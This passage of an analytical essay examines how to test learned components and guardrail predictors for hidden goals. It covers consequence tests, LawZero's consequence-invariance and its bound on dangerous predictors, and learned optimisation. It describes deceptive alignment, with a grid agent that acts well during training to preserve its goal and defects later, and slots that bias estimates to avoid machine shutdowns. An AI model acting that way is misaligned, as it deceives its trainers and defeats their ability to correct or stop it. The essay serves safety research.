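The tester has to guess which outcomes matter. A slot that favours one manufacturer's machines could pass the shutdown test easily.

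The guess about the goal doesn't have to be exact, because Kenton and colleagues' procedure can also detect an agent from a variable that lies between its action and its goal. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a set of variables accounts for the whole statistical connection between a system's choices and its goal, the system scores at least as high on those variables as on the goal itself. For example, a goal about next week can be detected by measuring tomorrow's variables, if they account for that whole connection.

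This helps less with a predictor, because the state of the world affects both the predictor's input and the eventual outcome. The set of variables then has to include both that state and the predictor's answer, and predicting accurately will count as a goal. In the extreme case, where the variables include the system's own outputs and any utility function is allowed, every deterministic system gets the maximum score.

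Bengio and colleagues use symmetries to avoid naming outcomes. If a predictor's prior knowledge doesn't distinguish between two futures, swapping them should swap its answers and change nothing else. In their example, a marker moves one step left or right along a line, and any probability between 1/4 and 3/4 that the predictor publishes for a step to the right becomes the true probability. The predictor can therefore steer the marker and still be perfectly accurate.

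Swapping left and right turns position 3 into position −3, so a predictor without a preference must give a step to the right at 3 the same probability as a step to the left at −3. A predictor that steers the marker towards 5 breaks this rule, because it gives a step to the right at 3 a probability of 0.75 and a step to the left at −3 only 0.25. A predictor that steers towards 0 also has a goal, but it passes because it gives both steps a probability of 0.25. Bengio and colleagues call this property a specification rather than a practical test, because a tester can only expose a goal by finding a symmetry that moves the outcomes the goal concerns.

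A goal may also affect outputs only in rare conditions, which any behavioural test can miss if it samples too few cases. In the machine example, suppose the slot never moves an estimate by more than 0.05. It can avoid a shutdown only if the threshold is just below the template's answer, so a tester who spreads thresholds evenly between 0 and 1 would detect this in about 5% of trials. The tester can detect it much more often by placing thresholds close to the template's answer, but must first guess that thresholds matter.

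### Results that are hard to interpret

Tests on trained systems can give less clear results. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the language model GPT-OSS-20B in small mazes. In one maze, a locked door blocked the route to the target, and the model fetched the key in every run. Removing the door made the key useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. In a maze with two equally short routes, one containing a useless key, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs.

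The model's pursuit of the key depended largely, but not entirely, on what the key was for. The rest could be a habit or a weak goal of collecting keys, and these results can't distinguish the two. Arghal and colleagues combine such tests with probes of the model's internal activity, and they point out that researchers have no established method for attributing goals to a system.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of their reasons is that a goal has no natural level of detail. A mouse that goes for the cheese might want this piece, any piece, or just to stop being hungry. They also argue that measuring goal-directedness becomes computationally intractable when several agents respond to one another.

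The objection about detail matters little here, because the tester only needs to know whether an output changes when it should stay the same, and doesn't need to identify the slot's goal. The objection about interaction is more serious in a solver, where each message affects the inputs to later calls. A planner could reach its outcome through many small changes, each within the tester's tolerance. The tester should therefore vary the consequences for whole runs of the solver as well as for single calls.

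### When an answer should depend on consequences

For some consequences, belief propagation itself determines whether an estimate should respond. Add a variable to the graph for whether the machine will stop, with a table of the probability that it stops given its condition $m$, faulty or sound. As long as nobody has observed whether it stops, the factor sums over both possibilities and sends back

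$$P(\text{stops} \mid m) + P(\text{keeps running} \mid m) = 1,$$

whether the machine is faulty or sound. A tester can change the table in any way and the estimate shouldn't move, which makes this an easy test for a learned message function.

Once someone reports that the machine has stopped, the message becomes just $P(\text{stops} \mid m)$. If this probability is 0.9 for a faulty machine and 0.2 for a sound one, the report multiplies the odds of a fault by 4.5. Changing the table should now change the estimate.

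A predictor that serves as a guardrail has to represent consequences, because its job is to predict what an action will cause. Bengio and colleagues stress that predicting consequences differs from selecting outputs for their consequences. Finding a representation of consequences inside such a predictor is therefore not evidence of a goal.

The hardest case is a forecast that affects what it forecasts. Suppose a bank's customers withdraw their money if the published probability of its collapse is at least 50%. The bank has a 90% chance of collapsing if they withdraw and a 10% chance if they don't. Forecasts of 10% and 90% are both correct once published, so the predictor's choice between them also determines how likely the bank is to collapse.

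Fornasiere and colleagues propose asking the predictor only how likely the collapse would be if the published answer were $q$, for various values of $q$. It would answer 0.1 for $q = 0.2$ and 0.9 for $q = 0.7$, without choosing $q$. In the design of Bengio and colleagues, separate code then picks among the self-consistent forecasts using explicit rules that people can audit. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that getting accurate answers to these counterfactual questions is still an open problem.

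### Withholding the information

The designer can also leave the shutdown threshold out of the slot's interface. A deterministic slot without carried state always gives the same output for the same input, so its output can't depend on a threshold it never receives. Leaving the threshold out rules out this dependence for every query, however rare, which no behavioural test can do.

The guarantee requires that the slot's other inputs don't reveal the threshold. If large machines have low thresholds and the messages reflect a machine's size, the slot can roughly infer the threshold. Withholding the threshold also can't remove a fixed bias. A slot that lowers every estimate by 0.03 prevents some shutdowns without any information about thresholds. That isn't goal-directed computation, and the slot would pass the consequence test, but some faulty machines would still keep running.

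Kenton and colleagues describe a less obvious way for information about consequences to reach a recommendation system. Tom Everitt, one of the group, had earlier proposed with other researchers that such a system should maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of actual clicks, to remove its incentive to change the user's opinions. But engineers commonly fit these models to past clicks, which partly reflect how earlier recommendations influenced people, so the system's choices still depend on that influence. A slot could get information about consequences in the same way if its training examples record what earlier outputs caused, so it is a separate requirement that the slot's training ignore consequences.

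How much accuracy a slot loses when it isn't told how its output will be used depends on the inference problem. An error-correcting decoder loses none, because what the recipient will do with a message has no bearing on which bits the sender transmitted. In the machine example, if low thresholds really are evidence of faults, a slot that isn't given the threshold returns 0.57 when the better estimate is 0.69. The designer might recover the difference by giving the slot the machine's breakdown history instead, since that history is what makes the threshold informative.

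A designer cannot withhold all information about consequences from a guardrail, because the description of the action it has to judge contains some. The designer can still withhold who will read its estimate of harm and what they will do with it, unless the estimate itself affects whether the harm occurs.

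## What the training process says about hidden goals

Keeping information about consequences out of a slot's inputs doesn't help much if training has already shaped the slot around those consequences. A designer therefore has reason to examine how the slot was trained, and can do so without looking inside it. This mostly gives evidence about how likely the slot is to contain a planner. Training scores a network on its outputs, as a fidelity test does, so it can't directly penalise a planner that returns the right answers. A planner is still unlikely if it wouldn't have improved those answers, or if gradient descent could hardly have reached it.

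### When training favours an internal optimiser

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, ask when a trained network will itself be an optimiser, meaning a system that searches possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents internally. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything, because its designer did the searching. Similarly, either training or the learned component itself can search for good outputs.

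A toy model in the paper shows when it pays to leave this work to the network. Suppose a task has $N$ kinds of instance, each of which needs completely different behaviour. Training supplies $P$ bits of optimisation, where one bit halves the set of candidates. It costs $f(x)$ of those bits to build a network that can do $x$ bits of searching by itself on each instance. Training divides the rest among the $N$ kinds, so each instance benefits from

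$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

bits in total. Take $P = 1{,}000$ and $f(x) = 10x^2$. With two kinds of instance, the best $x$ is 0.1, which adds 0.05 bits to the 500 that training would supply anyway. With 100 kinds, the best $x$ is 5, and the total rises from 10 bits to 12.5. With 200, it is best to spend all of training on the ability to search.

Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves out a lot, but it shows why variety matters. A slot that corrects messages in one error-correcting decoder can probably use nearly the same rule on every input, so $N$ is close to 1, whereas $N$ is very large for an estimator that answers questions about medicine, software and politics.

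The table lists this condition and several others from the paper, and applies them to these two cases.

| Condition | Effect on internal optimisers | Message corrector in a decoder | General estimator used as a guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied instances | More likely | Little variety | Great variety |
| Predicting people, who plan | More likely | No | Yes |
| Memory between steps | More likely | If it has carried state | None between queries in LawZero's design |
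| Pressure towards short descriptions, such as shared weights | More likely | Usually | Usually |
| Pressure to use little computation | Less likely | Strong in a small slot | Weaker |
| Optimisation built in by the designer | Less likely | Yes, in the template | Some, in the surrounding code |

The decoder looks fairly safe by this list. Its template already combines the evidence, so a search inside the slot would add little. A designer can reduce the risk further by removing carried state.

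Gradient descent must also be able to reach the optimiser. It changes weights in small steps, so a planner that helps only once complete is hard to find. The Sokoban planner may have been easy to find because extending a route by even one square helps a little. Hubinger and colleagues expected internal optimisers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, but researchers later found plans in a Sokoban design from that year.

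They also describe *deceptive alignment*, in which a network behaves well during training so that training won't change its goal. In their example, an agent wants to reach corner B of a grid, but training rewards corner A. The agent plays five rounds, and training stops after the second. If it goes to B in the first round, training changes its goal and it reaches B only once, whereas if it goes to A in the first two rounds, it keeps its goal and can go to B in the remaining three.

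This strategy makes sense only if the agent has a goal that extends beyond the next weight update, knows what training selects for, and expects the selection to end. A message corrector that receives only the log-odds of bits has almost no way to learn about its own training, but a guardrail trained on text about AI systems could have learned a good deal about how it is trained.

### Copying each step or training on the final answer

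A designer can train each call of a slot to reproduce the template's step, or train the whole solver on its final answer. The difference is visible even in a solver with two iterations.

Let $D$ be the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 2, let $x = (1, 2)$, and set $\lambda = 0$ to remove the penalty. The correct answer is $z = (1, 1)$, and ISTA reduces to gradient descent with step size $1/L = 1/4$. The slot supplies a separate step size for each iteration. Starting from $(0, 0)$, the reconstruction error $\tfrac{1}{2}\|x - Dz\|^2$ is 2.5.

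| Training target | First step size | Second step size | Error after first step | Error after second step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The template's step | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.281 | 0.158 |
| Lowest error right after each call | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.277 | 0.031 |
| Lowest final error | 1 | 0.25 | 18 | 0 |

A step of size $s$ multiplies the remaining gap in the first entry by $1 - s$ and the gap in the second by $1 - 4s$. After two steps, the gaps are

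$$(1 - s_1)(1 - s_2) \quad\text{and}\quad (1 - 4s_1)(1 - 4s_2).$$

Both are zero only if one step size is 1 and the other is 1/4, so the best first step depends on the second. Training on the final answer rewards the two calls for working together but doesn't favor either order, even though one order makes the error seven times worse before removing it. In that order, a tester who compared the first call with the template would find a large deviation, but it is harmless because the second call corrects it.

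Hubinger and colleagues explain that gradient descent adjusts each parameter given the current values of all the others, so how much a new component helps depends on what the rest of the network already does.

The slots in this example coordinate without goal-directed computation, because each holds only a constant found by the search that training carried out. But if $D$ varied from one problem to the next, no fixed pair of step sizes would always work. A larger slot that predicted how the next call would respond might then choose a better step, and training on the final answer would reward that. Training on the template's step would not, because the first call's target stays the same whatever the second call does.

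Even if a slot learned to look ahead in this way, training would not reward it for affecting anything outside the solver. The loss compares the final estimate with $(1, 1)$, which is already in the training data before the solver runs. An output can lower the loss through its effect on the next call, but not through how someone later uses the answer.

The middle row of the table is a compromise in which the designer trains each call to lower the error immediately and stops gradients from passing between calls. In this example, the final error is a fifth of the template's. (These two step sizes suit this particular $x$, whereas the pair 1 and 1/4 works for every $x$.) Blocking the gradients also removes the pressure that produced CycleGAN's hidden code, because training doesn't reward an earlier call for leaving useful information for a later one. But training then can't teach a slot to use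 openly carried state, which some solvers need, and a slot can still use a search to compute its own immediate output.

### Keeping real-world consequences out of training

Neither way of training rewards effects on the world as long as the data and the selection process are independent of those effects. LawZero requires this of its predictor and calls it *consequence invariance*. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer who predicts that his team will lose and then plays badly to make the prediction come true. Playing badly would improve his score if he were tested on matches he can influence, but not if he were tested on old ones.

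Bengio and colleagues require that the objective, the update rule and the choice among saved versions of the network all be independent of the consequences of deploying it. The last is easy to overlook. Suppose an engineer trains eight versions of the machine-fault solver, tries each one in a factory, and keeps the one that causes the fewest shutdowns. The engineer has selected for low estimates, even though no gradient carried information about shutdowns. Choosing one version out of eight supplies three bits of optimisation, which is enough to favour a biased slot but too little to build a planner.

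A predictor also has to learn to forecast consequences without training selecting it for causing them. Bengio and colleagues suggest an objective of the form

$$J(Q) = J_{\text{past}}(Q_{\text{past}}; D_n) + J_{\text{future}}(Q_{\text{future}}; \mathrm{sg}(Q_{\text{past}})).$$

Here $Q$ is the predictor and $D_n$ is a fixed dataset. $Q_{\text{past}}$ contains the predictor's explanations of the data, and $Q_{\text{future}}$ contains its forecasts. The stop-gradient operator $\mathrm{sg}$ treats the explanations as constants, so a forecast can use them but the loss on that forecast can't change them.

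They also apply the symmetry from their marker example to training itself. Let $\sigma$ be a swap of futures that prior knowledge doesn't distinguish, such as left and right, and let $\sigma Q$ be the mirrored version of a predictor $Q$. Training is consequence-invariant if, for every such swap,

$$p(\sigma Q \to \sigma Q') = p(Q \to Q'),$$

where $p(Q \to Q')$ is the probability that one training update turns $Q$ into $Q'$. Suppose training starts from a predictor that treats left and right alike. If it has a 1% chance of producing a particular preference for the right, it must also have a 1% chance of producing the mirrored preference for the left. The condition therefore permits accidental preferences but rules out a systematic push in one direction.

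Bengio and colleagues call this a strong requirement that is hard to check from behaviour, and they may eventually relax it. They haven't shown that the stop-gradient objective meets it. The exact relationship between the mathematical condition and the plain rule against consequence-dependent signals is also unresolved.

### A bound on dangerous predictors

The central theorem of Bengio and colleagues bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. The designers choose a harmful event $H$. Before releasing an answer, the surrounding code uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing it would raise the log-odds of $H$ compared with withholding it, and withholds the answer if the estimated increase reaches a threshold. A predictor is dangerous if deploying it behind this guardrail still raises the log-odds of $H$ by more than a chosen limit.

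They measure that increase using the ideal posterior, the probabilities that perfect reasoning from the prior and the dataset would produce. A hazard that the data don't reveal may therefore not count.

The theorem groups predictors into bands with nearly the same training loss and uses two quantities:

- $R$ is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band when the weights are random.
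- $C$ is a limit on how many times training can multiply the dangerous fraction within any band.

At every step of training,

$$\Pr(\text{the predictor is dangerous}) \le C R.$$

For example, if $R$ is one in a billion and $C$ is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million. If $C$ is a billion, the bound is 1, which holds for any probability.

In each band, the dangerous fraction is at most $R$ at initialisation, and training multiplies it by at most $C$. The fraction after training is therefore at most $CR$ in every band, and so is the average over the bands. The theorem assumes that a single finite $C$ works for all bands and all training steps, and that training never reaches a set of predictors that had zero probability at initialisation. The wider safety argument also assumes that the ideal posterior would be safe behind the guardrail.

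Bengio and colleagues prove the bound under these assumptions and also prove that the ideal posterior is consequence-invariant. They argue that $R$ and $C$ are small but don't prove it for any real predictor. As a fallback, they note that a predictor that converges to the ideal posterior becomes as safe as that posterior, whatever $C$ is. The theorem applies to the imperfect predictors that training produces before convergence.

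LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the result a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The result does not cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes, or agentic systems built on top of the predictor. The last exclusion matters in practice because a program that uses a goal-free predictor to choose its actions can still pursue goals. *The Case for Scientist AI* makes the stronger claim that the training "does not produce a schemer", but the theorem supports only the conclusion that a dangerous predictor is unlikely if $CR$ is small.

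### Why coordinated errors might be rare

The argument that $R$ is small starts from the observation that serious harm usually takes many errors that fit together. Bengio and colleagues imagine the predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To seriously harm 100 initially healthy users, it might have to approve 100 harmful messages to each of them, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction that made all 10,000 would be $0.01^{10{,}000} = 10^{-20{,}000}$.

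They stress that this number is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. An appendix gives a geometric version. Treat a predictor's errors as an arrow with $d$ coordinates that points in a random direction, and suppose that $m$ of the coordinates matter for the harm. On average, those $m$ receive a share $m/d$ of the total squared error. The chance that they receive a larger share $v$ or more is at most

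$$\exp\left[-\frac{d}{2}\left(v \ln\frac{v}{m/d} + (1-v)\ln\frac{1-v}{1-m/d}\right)\right].$$

With $d = 10{,}000$ and $m = 100$, the average share is 1%, and the chance of a share of 5% or more is below $10^{-89}$. With $d = 100$ and $m = 1$, the average share is still 1%, but the bound on that chance rises to 13%. Large shares are so rare in the first case because of the number of independent ways the predictor can be wrong.

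I think this is the weakest part of the argument. A neural network uses the same weights for every query, so its errors are far from independent. Bengio and colleagues suggest that $d$ is roughly the number of possible queries, or smaller if errors favour some directions. But small changes to a network with 150,000 parameters can move its answers in at most 150,000 independent directions, and a few of those may account for most of the variation. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in the appendix that the rarity can collapse if harmful errors line up with directions in which the loss is nearly flat.

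A network can fail without any coordination simply by ignoring the context of a query. It then gives the same probability of harm whether or not the system releases an answer, so the increase is always zero and a guardrail with a positive threshold approves everything. This may do little harm if the network releases only its own answers, because those answers are useless, but it would be disastrous if the network were used to check another AI system. A high training loss would usually reveal this failure, but a network that ignores only the part of the context relevant to $H$ could have a much lower loss. Bengio and colleagues require training to include enough safety-relevant queries, which should make such errors raise the loss substantially.

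They also respond to the worry that an optimiser might form inside the predictor. They argue that the cause of the errors doesn't matter, because harm requires the same rare pattern of errors whatever causes them. They concede that a predictor may have internal representations that never appear in its stated explanations, and they rely on the bound to cover those too.

However, a property that is rare at initialisation can still be common after training. Randomly initialised Sokoban networks almost never contain a working planner, yet training repeatedly produced one, so $C$ was enormous for the property "contains a planner". The reward in Sokoban made planning useful, whereas LawZero's objective gives no direct reward for causing $H$. This is a good reason to expect a smaller $C$, but it doesn't show how small.

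### Applying the argument to one slot

A designer can easily adopt consequence-invariant training for a single slot by training on a fixed dataset and choosing among versions by their error on held-out data. The designer can still train on the solver's final answer, because a later call inside the solver is not a consequence of deployment. Fornasiere and colleagues require the training signal to be myopic, which means it concerns only the accuracy of the answer to the current query. Training each call separately applies the same idea to individual calls inside the solver, which is stricter than LawZero's argument needs.

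The rarity argument applies less well here. LawZero's objective has one best predictor, the ideal posterior. A slot trained to copy the template also has one best set of outputs, but training on the final answer can allow several equally good sets, as the two orders of step sizes showed. Inspecting any single call may then not reveal why the solver is accurate.

Slots also have fewer independent ways to be wrong. At the extreme, a learned step size is one number that determines every error, so $d = 1$ and errors are normally coordinated. The capacity argument already shows that a constant can't plan, so this coordination isn't a sign of planning. But it makes the rarity argument weakest for small slots, where the capacity argument is strongest. The rarity argument could be more useful for slots with hundreds of thousands of parameters, if their errors vary in many independent directions.

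The theorem's algebra holds for any property, so a designer could replace "dangerous" with "contains a planner". But the argument that $R$ is small would no longer apply, because a planner that computes the template's answers makes no harmful errors. Even with the original property, the theorem can support only a version of the weak non-agency claim limited to serious harm.

### Measuring how rare the errors are

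A designer could test the assumption on the machine-fault solver by counting cases of shutdown avoidance. The designer can detect these by connecting and disconnecting the shutdown system.

To estimate $R$, the designer needs random slots whose loss is as low as a trained slot's, but drawing weights at random will almost never produce one. Bengio and colleagues suggest exploring networks within a loss band with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a noisy form of gradient descent. The sampler has to match the distribution of initial weights within the band, or the designer will measure the property's rarity under a different distribution. The designer then trains many slots in the ordinary way and finds the fraction with the property among those that end in the same band. Dividing this fraction by the fraction among the sampled slots estimates how much more common training makes the property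 within the band.

By the rule of three, establishing a bound of one in a million would take about three million independent samples, none of which has the property. Bengio and colleagues likewise say that sampling can refute a claim that $R$ is small but can't confirm it. Deliberately searching for dangerous predictors within a band is a more efficient way to refute it.

They also propose a check on $C$. Within a band, the tester checks whether quantities that affect training, such as gradient size or loss curvature, predict which networks have the dangerous property. If they do, training could concentrate on those networks by accident. As with probes, the tester should first try the whole procedure on slots deliberately trained to have the property.
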